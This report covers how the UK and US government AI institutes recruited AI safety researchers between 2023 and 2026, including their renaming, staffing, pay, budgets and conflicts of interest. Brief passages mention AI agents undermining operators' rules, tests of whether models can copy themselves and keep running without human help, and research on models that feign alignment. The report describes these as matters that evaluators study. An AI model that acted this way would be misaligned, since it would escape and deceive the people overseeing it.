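# Recruitment of AI safety researchers into the UK and US government AI institutes, 2023–2026

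## The institutes, their changing names and the AI safety community

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their possible dangers. Both began in 2023 under other names. Neither government had many people who could do this work, so both institutes hired some of their senior staff from the AI safety community, meaning the researchers and organisations whose main work is preventing severe harm from advanced AI, including the loss of human control over it. Observers disagree about whether these recruits gained real influence over governments and AI companies or only held posts without power.

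### Frontier models, evaluations and alignment

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, summarise contracts and answer questions about chemistry, unlike a program that only plays chess. The AI Security Institute compared models on cyber tasks and found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which anyone can download, performed about as well as the closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. On that measure, a government that finds a dangerous cyber ability in a company's newest model has perhaps half a year before anyone can download a model with a similar ability.

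An evaluation tests what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. The simplest kind is a benchmark, in effect a standardised exam for AI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a benchmark that the company Scale AI built with the US government's testing centre and released in October 2026. It consists of 600 chemistry questions, such as how to synthesise a protein, whose answers could serve harmless or harmful purposes. Experts curated the questions and PhD-level evaluators reviewed them. Scale kept the questions out of circulation so that no model could have been trained on the answers, then tested roughly 30 frontier models.

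The models answered about half the questions correctly, and the best of them about 67%. Their danger ratings differed widely from the experts', and they usually answered questions even when they had identified them as open to misuse. These are the company's own figures, but they show why testers measure ability and safeguards separately. A model may fail to help a poisoner because it lacks the chemistry knowledge or because its safeguards make it refuse.

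Other evaluations give a model a long task to carry out on its own, or have specialists use prompts to try to get past its safeguards (jailbreaking). Pre-deployment evaluations require the developer to provide access to a model before its public release, which companies have mostly done under voluntary agreements rather than a legal duty. Such tests cannot catch every risk. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) pointed out that many risks come from the setting in which a model is used rather than from the model itself.

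Alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. This is difficult because developers train a model by rewarding outputs that score well, rather than specifying its aims directly, and the model can learn to score well in ways that nobody wanted. Safeguards deal with people who ask a model for harmful help, whereas alignment deals with what the system itself does. Control, a related field, aims to limit the damage when alignment has failed. The three overlap in practice, but even a perfectly obedient model would be dangerous in the hands of a criminal, and refusing every criminal's requests would not guarantee that a model obeys its owner. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, US federal guidance of October 2026 addresses this last problem, covering AI agents that act without instruction in ways that undermine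 the rules their operators have set.

### The AI safety community in early 2023

At the start of 2023 a few hundred people worldwide worked full time on severe risks from AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley had studied the problem since the 2000s, and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, under the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had brought it into academic philosophy. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, led the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Newer groups such as Redwood Research ran experiments on language models, and the Alignment Research Center tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before OpenAI released it in March 2023. The Centre for the Governance of AI, in Oxford, studied policy. OpenAI and DeepMind also had staff working on alignment, and former OpenAI employees had founded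 Anthropic in 2021 with safety as its declared purpose. Many of the people best able to test a model for a government had therefore worked for the company that made it, or with people who now worked there.

Much of the community's money, and many of its younger members, came through effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the most effective ways to do good. Its early followers gave mainly to global health and poverty relief. Part of the movement then took up longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, because most of the people who will ever live may live then. On this view, an event that could kill everyone or permanently end human control matters a great deal even if it is unlikely, and many longtermists ranked advanced AI first among such risks. Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, paid for a good deal of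 the safety research done outside companies. A second funder, the FTX Future Fund, had collapsed in November 2022 along with the cryptocurrency exchange behind it. The movement and the community overlapped heavily but never completely. Russell came to the subject from mainstream computer science, many safety researchers did not call themselves effective altruists, and much of the movement's giving still went to health.

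### Why the governments had to recruit

A handful of private companies built the frontier models of 2023. They owned the computing power, kept the details of their newest systems to themselves, and paid salaries that a civil service could not match. Officials could not easily learn from published research how to probe an unreleased model for dangerous abilities, because few people outside the companies and the safety community had ever tried.

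Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of the new British taskforce on AI in June 2023. A year later, he wrote in the progress report that when he arrived "there was just one AI researcher" working for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry responsible for AI. The researcher was Nitarshan Rajkumar, the Secretary of State's adviser on AI policy.

The figure covers only DSIT, which was then four months old. The signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the defence laboratories employed technical staff of their own. Hogarth also gave the figure while reporting on his own hiring, when a low starting point could make his progress look greater. Even so, DSIT was the department that was supposed to lead, and one policy adviser could not do the work of a testing team.

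In the United States, the obvious place for such work was the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. NIST had computer scientists and had published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in January 2023, but it had no unit for testing frontier models for dangerous abilities.

### Names, dates and legal footing

| Name | Dates | Parent department | Legal basis |
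|---|---|---|---|
| **United Kingdom** | | | |
| Foundation Model Taskforce | April to September 2023 | DSIT | Ministerial decision; no statute |
| Frontier AI Taskforce | September to November 2023 | DSIT | As above |
| AI Safety Institute | November 2023 to February 2025 | DSIT | As above |
| AI Security Institute (present name) | Since 14 February 2025 | DSIT; Cabinet Office under the reorganisation of July 2026 | As above |
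| **United States** | | | |
| US AI Safety Institute | November 2023 to June 2025 | Commerce Department, within NIST | Executive action; no authorization from Congress |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | June 2025 to autumn 2026 | Commerce Department, within NIST | As above |
| Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI; present name) | Since autumn 2026 | Commerce Department, within NIST | As above |

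The UK institute has remained the same organisation through its changes of name. The 2023 taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November of that year, the month of the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, when ministers wanted more emphasis on crime and national security. People use the abbreviation AISI for both names.

In July 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, dissolved DSIT. *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a Cabinet Office fact sheet of 22 July, says that the Cabinet Office takes over the institute, AI strategy and the adoption of AI in the public sector. Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* interpreted the move as tightening central control of AI, and also reported critics' fears that losing the department would weaken the government's attention to AI safety. On 12 October the Cabinet Office and the institute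 jointly issued a press release, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), but the institute's home page still placed it in DSIT. The institute's name had not changed by 30 November, when the Prime Minister's office published a letter to Burnham from the AI Security Institute (2026).

The same reorganisation created an "AI Taskforce" in the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. This AI Taskforce is a different body from the 2023 taskforce.

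Sources disagree about when the US institute was established. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* dates it to November 2023, under President Biden's executive order on AI, and MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* also gives 2023. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* gives "late 2024", which cannot be right because the British progress report of May 2024 refers to an agreement between the UK and US institutes signed the month before.

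President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, in his first week back in office, but the institute continued to operate. On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST (2025) told its staff and advisers that the centre would stay within the agency. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described its main role as "more or less the same" despite the move away from the word "safety".

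The centre's present name comes from an executive order that Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that the order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage. The order applies to the executive branch as far as the law permits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), and the centre had its new title by mid-October. Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a system better than humans at every intellectual task, but NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* uses "SI" for ordinary commercial AI models when it describes voluntary agreements with "SI developers" and unclassified evaluations of "SI capabilities". Older publications keep the older labels, and the same web page lists a summer assessment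 of a Chinese model under the name "CAISI".

Neither body has its own statute. The British institute began as a directorate of a department, and ministers can rename, move or close it without a vote in Parliament. FedScoop noted in 2026 that the American centre still lacked formal authorization from Congress. Anyone who takes a job there may see its remit, reporting line and budget change with the administration. By November 2026 some of the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

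Members of Congress from both parties have tried to make the centre permanent. A draft bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would write it into law and authorise $100 million a year for it from fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop. MeriTalk reported that Obernolte argued at a hearing that the institute had kept many of the same functions under both presidents and that it was unhealthy for each administration to start a new agency. The House Science Committee advanced his bill on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would still leave standards voluntary.

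### Who counts as a recruit from the safety community

A recruit from the AI safety community is someone who, before joining one of these bodies, had worked at a safety research organisation or on a company's safety or alignment team, or had done research on severe risk from AI. Experience in machine learning or AI policy alone is not enough, so an engineer who made a search engine faster does not count, nor does an official who drafted rules on facial recognition.

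In 2024 the AI Security Institute named Geoffrey Irving as one of its research directors. He had worked on safety at OpenAI and then led alignment research at DeepMind. At OpenAI he was the lead author of a 2018 proposal in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, so that each exposes the other's errors.

Yarin Gal, a research director alongside him, is harder to classify. Gal is an Oxford professor of machine learning known for methods of estimating how uncertain a neural network's answers are. This work has obvious uses for safety in the everyday sense, since a medical system could refer a patient to a doctor when its uncertainty is high. But it concerns reliability rather than severe harm from advanced AI, so on that work alone he falls outside the rule. Counting reliability research as part of the field would include him and somewhat raise the share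 of safety recruits among the institute's early leaders.

The rule classifies people by their careers, not their beliefs. Someone who spent two years on a company's alignment team counts even if they are sceptical of effective altruism, but a lifelong effective altruist who has only built recommendation software does not. The AI Security Institute advertises "senior alumni from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford", but most people at all three work on things other than AI safety, so whether one of these alumni counts depends on what they did there.

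## How the UK taskforce hired safety researchers in 2023

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government committed an initial £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are AI models trained on very large amounts of data and adaptable to many tasks. Ministers wanted to repeat the success of the Vaccine Taskforce, a small unit led by an investor from outside the civil service, which had secured Britain's COVID-19 vaccines in 2020.

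Safety was only one of the taskforce's aims. In the launch announcement, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, UK ministers planned to spend the money on infrastructure for foundation models and on procurement for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. They also wanted "sovereign" British capabilities and faster economic growth. This plan called for engineers and procurement officers more than for alignment researchers.

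By June the emphasis had shifted towards safety. Sunak had announced a global AI safety summit for later in the year, and the taskforce had a chair, Ian Hogarth, whose priority was safety research. In a public call for recruits, which a reader copied to the Effective Altruism Forum as *UK Foundation Model Task Force Expression of Interest*, Hogarth wrote that he had "£100m to spend on AI safety". He later told TIME, for its profile *Ian Hogarth*, that no state had invested more in the field. That claim holds only if the whole sum counts as safety spending, and ministers had not presented it that way in April. In September, a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament still described the money as helping the country adopt safe AI, though it said the new name, Frontier AI Taskforce, recognised the taskforce's role in evaluating risk.

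### Hogarth's views on AI risk

Hogarth had studied machine learning as an engineering student at Cambridge, co-founded the music company Songkick and, since 2014, backed more than 50 AI start-ups. In the month of the launch, he published a long essay in the *Financial Times*, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (2023). He used "God-like AI" to mean a computer that learns and develops on its own, can transform the world around it, and might make the human race obsolete or destroy it. He was angry that a few private companies were racing to build such a system without democratic oversight. He had also signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4.

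His suggestions for regulation went further than anything the government was considering. In a thought experiment he called "The Island", the law would allow work on God-like AI only inside a highly secure facility cut off from outside networks, and nobody could sell the results until the system was provably safe. He also favoured turning the leading companies into an intergovernmental laboratory like Cern, the European particle physics centre. He argued for tackling the bias and errors of existing systems alongside future harms.

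The taskforce had no power to do any of this, but safety researchers could tell from the essay what sort of person they would be working for. The reader who passed on Hogarth's call to effective altruists cited the essay and said he "seems to take X-risks from AI seriously". X-risks, or existential risks, are those that threaten human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

The essay also said that he and his co-author on an annual report about the AI industry had counted fewer than 100 alignment researchers across the leading AI companies in 2021. They made up about 2% of DeepMind's staff and 7% of OpenAI's. With so few researchers, the taskforce was likely to find hiring difficult, and anyone it hired from those teams would leave a noticeable gap.

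### His investments

Hogarth disclosed in the essay that he owned a small stake in Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the taskforce expected to test. *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the UK government's June announcement of his appointment, said he had agreed to measures against conflicts of interest, including selling personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for those models, but did not name the companies.

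*Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, lists four investments that Hogarth and the department's most senior official, the Permanent Secretary, identified as directly within the taskforce's scope: Anthropic, the alignment start-up Conjecture, the AI security company Lakera, and Stability AI, which makes image generators. Hogarth sold the first three at prices calculated as of June 2023, so that he could not profit from anything that happened after he became chair. He arranged to receive no personal gain from his Stability AI shares. He also sold his stake in Faculty, a British AI company that he and the Permanent Secretary had judged out of scope, although the taskforce later named it as a partner.

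Hogarth chaired the taskforce unpaid and kept his job at Plural, his venture capital fund. He agreed to stay out of Plural's decisions on companies within the taskforce's scope, to take no part in government procurement where he had a financial interest, and not to share non-public information with outside interests. He told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that there was "some definite lunacy" in selling valuable shares to take the role.

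The terms were fairly strict, particularly the rule on prices, but outsiders could not check them. The Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records that at the same hearing its chair, Baroness Stowell, urged the government to publish how it was handling Hogarth's conflicts of interest. Hogarth welcomed the idea but wanted to wait until the sales were complete. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology first published his interests on 18 October 2024, sixteen months after he started and long after he had chosen his first staff and partners.

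### A direct line to the Prime Minister

Hogarth reported jointly to the Prime Minister and the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology. The chair of a new unit inside a ministry would normally deal with senior officials, who would go to ministers, who might then raise the matter with Downing Street.

Sunak also gave the taskforce one of his own senior staff, Ollie Ilott, who became its director. Ilott had led the Prime Minister's domestic private office, the team that manages the flow of domestic policy to and from the Prime Minister. Before that he had run the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team in the first year of the pandemic and worked on Brexit. He was not an AI expert, but Hogarth, who had never worked in government, wanted somebody who knew how to assemble a team there quickly. In the taskforce's first progress report, published on 7 September (Frontier AI Taskforce,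 2023), Hogarth credited Ilott with the energy of General Groves, the army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project.

Access to the Prime Minister brought the taskforce attention and helped it move faster, but ordinary rules still applied. The Permanent Secretary was accountable for its spending, the Treasury applied its usual controls, and appointments had to comply with the department's policy on conflicts of interest.

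Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning, told the Lords committee that an organisation can absorb outside expertise by placing experts close to the people who deal with a problem every day, or by gathering them in a separate central group, as the taskforce did. He argued that a central group takes in deep technical knowledge faster but finds it hard to spread that knowledge through the rest of the organisation. He generally supported the taskforce, but wondered why its security work was not in the Ministry of Defence.

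### Four ways in

Hogarth invited AI specialists and safety researchers anywhere in the world to fill in an online form. He and Nitarshan Rajkumar, the adviser who had paused his PhD in April to join the department, began hiring in July. Some of the experts they found took government jobs, while others kept their university posts, came for a few months, or worked through an outside organisation.

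The Frontier AI Taskforce named few of its early employees, but it listed where they had worked: Microsoft, DeepMind and three American safety organisations (the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety). It did not say how many people came from each, so the list could describe five people or most of the team.

Yarin Gal became the taskforce's research director while remaining an associate professor at Oxford. This suited both sides, since a professor with a research group and doctoral students has a lot to lose by resigning to join a government body less than five months old. But it meant the taskforce had to share its most senior researcher with Oxford.

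David Krueger and Rumman Chowdhury were short-term consultants to the taskforce. Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge whose group worked on deep learning and alignment, helped plan its research before the summit. Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members* called his role consultative. He left after six months for academic work and advocacy on AI safety. Chowdhury arrived in October to work on evaluating social harms and on safety infrastructure, and remained chief executive of Humane Intelligence, a non-profit she had co-founded. Her engagement had ended by early February.

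**Agreements with outside organisations.** The taskforce also worked with outside organisations whose staff it could not hire. ARC Evals, which had grown out of the Alignment Research Center, tested for "autonomous replication and adaptation", in effect whether a model could copy itself to other computers and keep running there without human help. It had already run such tests for OpenAI and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety, under Dan Hendrycks, was to help the taskforce deal with the wider scientific community before the summit. Redwood Research and the policy institute RAND also worked on evaluations.

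The taskforce also partnered early on with the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits, where Heidy Khlaaf led the work on cyber risks. Khlaaf had previously led the safety evaluation of Codex, OpenAI's programming model. Another early partner, the Collective Intelligence Project, develops ways for the public to help govern new technology. It lent the taskforce its co-founders, Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, to design social evaluations.

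By the end of October the taskforce had 11 partners. It had added Advai, Faculty, Gryphon Scientific, Apollo Research and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds open-source tools for sharing access to data and models. Apollo studied deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. Only four of the 11 worked mainly on preventing severe harm from advanced AI: ARC Evals, Redwood, the Center for AI Safety and Apollo. By February 2024 there were more than 20 partners, including Fuzzy Labs, Pattern Labs and FutureHouse, which were helping to build the tests.

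The taskforce justified its existence by arguing that a neutral third party should test models, so that companies would not be "marking their own homework". Hiring ARC Evals only partly fit that argument. Its staff had more relevant experience than almost anyone, but they had gained it by working with the companies and would need the companies' cooperation again. None of the first three progress reports gives the value or length of any partnership, so it is hard to judge how much of the taskforce's early work its own employees did.

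### The advisory board

In September Hogarth announced an advisory board of seven, including two AI researchers. Yoshua Bengio had shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning. Paul Christiano had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI and co-founded the Alignment Research Center, and he would join the US institute in 2024. Three members worked in national security: Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, the government's chief scientific adviser for national security. The other two were Helen Stokes-Lampard, a general practitioner who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, and the vice chair, Matt Clifford, a technology investor who was also preparing the summit for Sunak.

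Hogarth told the Lords that Bengio, Christiano, Keast-Butler and Collins had probably never sat on a board together. Companies had been trying to work out on their own whether their models could help someone carry out a cyber or biological attack. GCHQ and other parts of the state already employed people who had spent their careers working on such threats, but few knew the newest models. The board was meant to introduce the two groups.

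The group was narrow in other respects. Baroness Harding, a member of the Lords committee, pointed out that it had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. She contrasted it with the 1980s inquiry into embryology, which the philosopher Mary Warnock led. Hogarth replied that he was 11 weeks into the job and would appoint more members, and that Stokes-Lampard could speak for patients. He called it "a sequencing challenge" and said national security came first because delay there could do the most harm. Harding was not persuaded that AI researchers alone could design safeguards for society. Chowdhury's appointment seven weeks later partly met her objection, but the appointment did not last long.

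The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit, was harsher in Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023), arguing that the taskforce might serve private interests and the effective altruism movement. It reported that Krueger had received about $2.3 million from bodies linked to the movement. It also reported that Christiano had been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and had lived with its executive director when the foundation gave $30 million to OpenAI, Christiano's employer at the time.

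These ties illustrate how few people and funders the field had in 2023. They do not show that either man gave the government bad or self-interested advice, and grants to an academic usually pay for a research group, not the academic himself. The article had better reason to ask whether Christiano, one of Hogarth's advisers, still had a financial interest in OpenAI, because the department had made Hogarth sell comparable holdings. Byline Times reported that the department did not answer that question or explain how its standard policy on conflicts worked in practice.

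### Counting years of experience

Hogarth measured progress by the research team's total years of frontier AI experience. The department had started with three years, all Rajkumar's. By 7 September the total was over 50. In its second progress report, on 30 October, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) gave the total as 150 years and described this as a tripling of the team's capacity.

Counting years of experience makes some sense, because a headcount would treat a recent graduate and a former team leader as equals, and a small testing team depends heavily on its senior people. But the total doesn't show the size of the team. Hogarth told the Lords on 12 September that he had ten people with real frontier expertise. If the 50 years referred to those ten, they averaged about five years each. The October report gave no headcount, so the increase from 50 to 150 years could mean twenty more researchers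 with five years each or five professors with twenty years each.

The total years of "frontier AI experience" also don't show how many of the recruits came from the safety community. The taskforce never defined the term in its reports, and five years spent making models more capable would presumably add as much to the total as five years spent on alignment. It also didn't explain whether someone who kept a university job counted in full.

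Growth then slowed. *AI Safety Institute*, the third progress report (Hogarth, 2024), put the team's total experience at 168 years in January, up from 150 in November. Krueger and Chowdhury left at about this time, but the net increase doesn't show how much of the slowdown was due to departures and how much to slow hiring. This report did give a headcount of 23 technical researchers and a target of 50 to 60 by the end of the year. The headcount is more useful than total experience because readers can compare it with the size of a company's safety team.

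### Competing with the companies

The hardest part of building the taskforce, according to its second progress report, was persuading leading AI researchers to join the government. Hogarth told the Lords that companies were offering people ten times as much pay to stay in the private sector. Researchers also valued the prestige of the leading laboratories and the chance to learn from colleagues there, which a new government office could not easily match.

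His answer was "we can compete on mission". Recruits would join the first team in any G7 government able to evaluate the risks of frontier models, and would work for the public rather than for shareholders. Job advertisements made the same appeal. Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive* quoted one seeking candidates who "care deeply about the societal impacts and long-term implications of their work".

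Besides appealing to researchers' idealism, Hogarth sought access to unreleased models and supported Isambard-AI, a publicly funded supercomputer planned for Bristol. Without models to test and computers to run them on, researchers would soon regret leaving a company. On a visit to the San Francisco Bay Area, he learned that AI researchers in the industry had been privately urging people they knew to join the taskforce.

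An appeal to mission works best on people who already believe that advanced AI could be catastrophic and that governments are unprepared. In 2023 many of those people belonged to the safety community, so Hogarth's method could draw heavily on that community even if he did not favour it. Someone who thought these fears exaggerated would have had much less reason to take a large pay cut.

### Leung, Irving and Summerfield

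Jade Leung was the first senior hire from a leading AI company that the taskforce announced. She joined in October 2023 from OpenAI, where she had led work on the governance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. That work covered regulation, international agreements and safety protocols for future models.

Geoffrey Irving joined from Google DeepMind as a research director in February 2024, after the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute. When Hogarth and Rajkumar first approached researchers in July 2023, one potential recruit doubted that they would "ever get someone like Geoffrey Irving". A well-known researcher can attract others, and Hogarth used Irving's name in a report to invite applications.

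Irving explained his decision on AISI's website. He wrote that most people at AI companies meant well, but that market pressure constantly pushed them to put speed ahead of caution, and that governments could help companies coordinate on something safer. He also thought he could achieve more at the institute than on a company's safety team. He believed every kind of safety work needed more people, but that the shortage was worse in technical work close to policy, especially among senior researchers. All but one of the people he consulted agreed.

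If a company can replace a departing alignment researcher more easily than a government can find one, the move does some good overall. That partly answers the worry that the government was weakening the companies' own safety teams. Irving accepted that it would be bad if all technical safety researchers worked close to policy. He was also explaining his own choice on his employer's website, so he was hardly a neutral judge. In 2023 the institute had only a couple of dozen researchers, so there was little danger of it hiring away most of the companies' safety staff.

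Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, became a research director at the same time, in charge of work on societal impacts. He had begun collaborating with DeepMind when it was a small start-up. With Gal, the institute now had three research directors.

The table lists the people the government named as joining the taskforce or institute up to February 2024. It leaves out the advisory board, whose members did not run the work, and Rajkumar, who joined the department before Hogarth.

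| Name | Announced | Previous post | Role | Route | Safety recruit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | June 2023 | Plural (kept) | Chair | Ministerial appointment, unpaid | No |
| Ollie Ilott | September 2023 | Prime Minister's private office | Director | Move within government | No |
| Yarin Gal | September 2023 | University of Oxford (kept) | Research director | Academic keeping his post | No |
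| David Krueger | September 2023 | University of Cambridge (kept) | Planning the research programme | Short consultancy | Yes |
| Divya Siddarth | September 2023 | Collective Intelligence Project | Social evaluations | Secondment from a partner | No |
| Saffron Huang | September 2023 | Collective Intelligence Project | Social evaluations | Secondment from a partner | No |
| Jade Leung | October 2023 | OpenAI | Safety protocols and governance | Employed staff | Yes |
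| Rumman Chowdhury | October 2023 | Humane Intelligence (kept) | Societal impacts and safety infrastructure | Short consultancy | No |
| Geoffrey Irving | February 2024 | Google DeepMind | Research director | Employed staff | Yes |
| Chris Summerfield | February 2024 | University of Oxford | Research director, societal impacts | Academic; terms not announced | No |

Of the ten, Irving, Krueger and Leung count as recruits from the AI safety community. Irving and Krueger clearly qualify because both had worked on alignment. Leung is closer to the line, since experience in AI policy alone does not qualify, but she counts because her work at OpenAI included safety protocols for much more capable future systems. Hogarth does not count because he had not worked as a safety researcher, although he had written about extinction and invested his own money in alignment start-ups. Summerfield is the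 most debatable exclusion. Hogarth wrote that Summerfield had been "thinking about these problems for a long time", but Summerfield's career was in neuroscience and the announcement mentioned no research on severe risks.

The share was higher among the four senior researchers and governance experts still there in February 2024, two of whom count (Leung and Irving, but not Gal or Summerfield). Most of the 23 technical researchers remained unnamed, so the overall share could be much higher or lower.

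## Staff numbers, pay and leadership at the UK institute since 2024

At the start of 2024 the UK institute had 23 technical researchers and wanted 50 to 60 by the end of the year. In May, when it next gave a number, it had over 30. It was adding about two a month, and to reach even 50 it would have had to add nearly three a month for the rest of the year, assuming nobody left.

In June 2026 AISI said it had more than 100 technical staff, not counting people who work on policy, operations and strategy. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a reprint of a New York Times article from May, gave a lower figure of roughly 100 employees in all. The official figure is probably more accurate, since the institute presumably knows its own staffing better than a reporter does. But it covers "technical staff", whereas the 2024 figures covered "technical researchers",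 and a software engineer who maintains the institute's computers might count as technical staff but not as a researcher. The research team may therefore have grown a little less than the threefold increase the figures suggest.

| Date | Number | Group counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | AI researchers in DSIT | AI Security Institute |
| Early 2024 | 23 | Technical researchers | Third progress report |
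| May 2024 | Over 30 | Technical researchers | AI Security Institute |
| May 2026 | Roughly 100 | All employees | The Indian Express |
| June 2026 | Over 100 | Technical staff | AISI |

These figures don't show how many of the staff came from the AI safety community. The AI Security Institute still wants such people. Of the eight openings it listed on 12 October 2026, one was for a team leader in alignment and another was for a researcher on its alignment red team (a red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses). Four of the eight were general invitations to express interest, including one for a research director.

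### The San Francisco office

In May 2024 the institute, whose researchers were in London, announced a second office in San Francisco. Hogarth said it would help the institute work closely with the Americans and recruit on both sides of the Atlantic. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in the city, and many of the people the institute wanted already lived nearby. An engineer with a home and family in California might take a pay cut to work for a government but refuse to move to London as well.

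It is unclear how much hiring the American office has done. Hogarth promised in 2024 that vacancies there would open soon, but all eight of the institute's openings in October 2026 were in London. In a 2025 advertisement, AI Security Institute's *Research Director*, the institute wanted even its most senior researchers in the London office at least three days a week. It may have already filled its American posts or recruited for them elsewhere.

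### Pay

The institute has five pay levels for technical staff. The figures below come from Tech Nation's copy of an institute job advertisement, *Cyber Security researcher*.

| Level | Total pay | Base salary | Technical talent allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £35,720 | £29,280–£39,280 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £42,495 | £42,505–£52,505 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £55,805 | £49,195–£59,195 |
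| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £68,770 | £56,230–£66,230 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £68,770 | £76,230 |

The base salary follows civil service grades, and the allowance roughly doubles it. AISI tells applicants that the allowance is ordinary pay, which they can spend as they like, but the employer's pension contribution of about 29% applies only to the base salary. At level 7 the contribution is worth about £20,000 a year, less than half of what it would be if the allowance counted too. AISI sets these salaries outside the pay framework that government departments use for other digital specialists, so its researchers can earn much more than a programmer of similar rank in another ministry.

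The institute still pays badly compared with AI companies. The Indian Express reported in 2026 that many staff had turned down packages worth several million dollars. A $2 million offer would be about ten times the institute's top rate of £145,000 (about $195,000), the same gap Hogarth described in 2023. Such offers go to a small number of sought-after researchers and usually consist largely of shares. Advertised salaries suggest a smaller gap for everyone else. In 2025 Anthropic typically advertised research engineering jobs in San Francisco at around $300,000 or more, excluding shares, which is about one and a half times the institute's maximum.

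The institute's pay scale has hardly changed since 2024. An AI Safety Institute advertisement from May 2024 listed the same pay for levels 4 to 6 as the table shows, and the usual ceiling for senior technical staff was £145,000 in both 2025 and May 2026. Prices rose over those two years, so the same salary bought less. The institute can make exceptions for its leaders, and in 2025 it was willing to consider paying a research director more than this ceiling.

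### Keeping staff

The May 2024 advertisement offered a temporary post of 12 to 24 months, which could also be a loan from another department or a secondment from an outside employer. The civil service normally has to fill permanent jobs through "fair and open" competition, but a department can avoid some of that process by offering a temporary contract. This helped the institute hire quickly. It also meant that someone who joined on a temporary contract in the summer of 2024 would need a new one by the summer of 2026, just as the institute was trying to grow. Some staff call their time there a "tour of duty", implying that they will leave.

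Security clearance is another difficulty. AISI warns applicants that the common levels of vetting usually require at least two years' recent residence in the UK, and the highest level usually requires ten. Not every job needs clearance, but a researcher who arrives from California may be unable to read or contribute to the classified material that colleagues from GCHQ are working on. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* quotes an expert who made the same point about foreign specialists and added that rigid promotion rules frustrate staff.

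In September 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that several of the institute's staff were on sick leave because of stress. SBS's *AI 기업, 우리 목숨 걸고 도박"…안전 우려에 떠나는 연구원들*, a South Korean summary of that report, attributed the low morale to tight schedules for testing unreleased models and alarm at how quickly the models were improving. A former employee quoted in Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления* said that people's belief that they were working on the most important problem in the world could make the workplace very stressful and sometimes toxic.

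The sources were anonymous, and "several" people out of more than a hundred may not be unusual for a demanding office. But the former employee's explanation is plausible, because people who take a job for its mission rather than its pay may find it hard to go home when a possibly dangerous model still needs testing.

### The budget

DSIT (2025) allotted the institute £66 million for the financial year 2025–26 and £60 million for each of the next four years in its research spending plans. Those four years total the £240 million that Civil Service World's *Spending Review* had reported in June 2025 as the institute's share of the department's settlement. The settlement therefore cut annual funding by about 9% and then froze it until March 2030. DSIT described the money as enough "to maintain current operations". At 2% inflation, £60 million in 2029–30 would buy about as much as £57 million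 in 2026–27.

In June 2026 the institute's website still listed its funding as £66 million per financial year, when the planned figure was already £60 million. The page may have been out of date, or the institute may have received more than planned, since DSIT had warned that its figures were only a guide.

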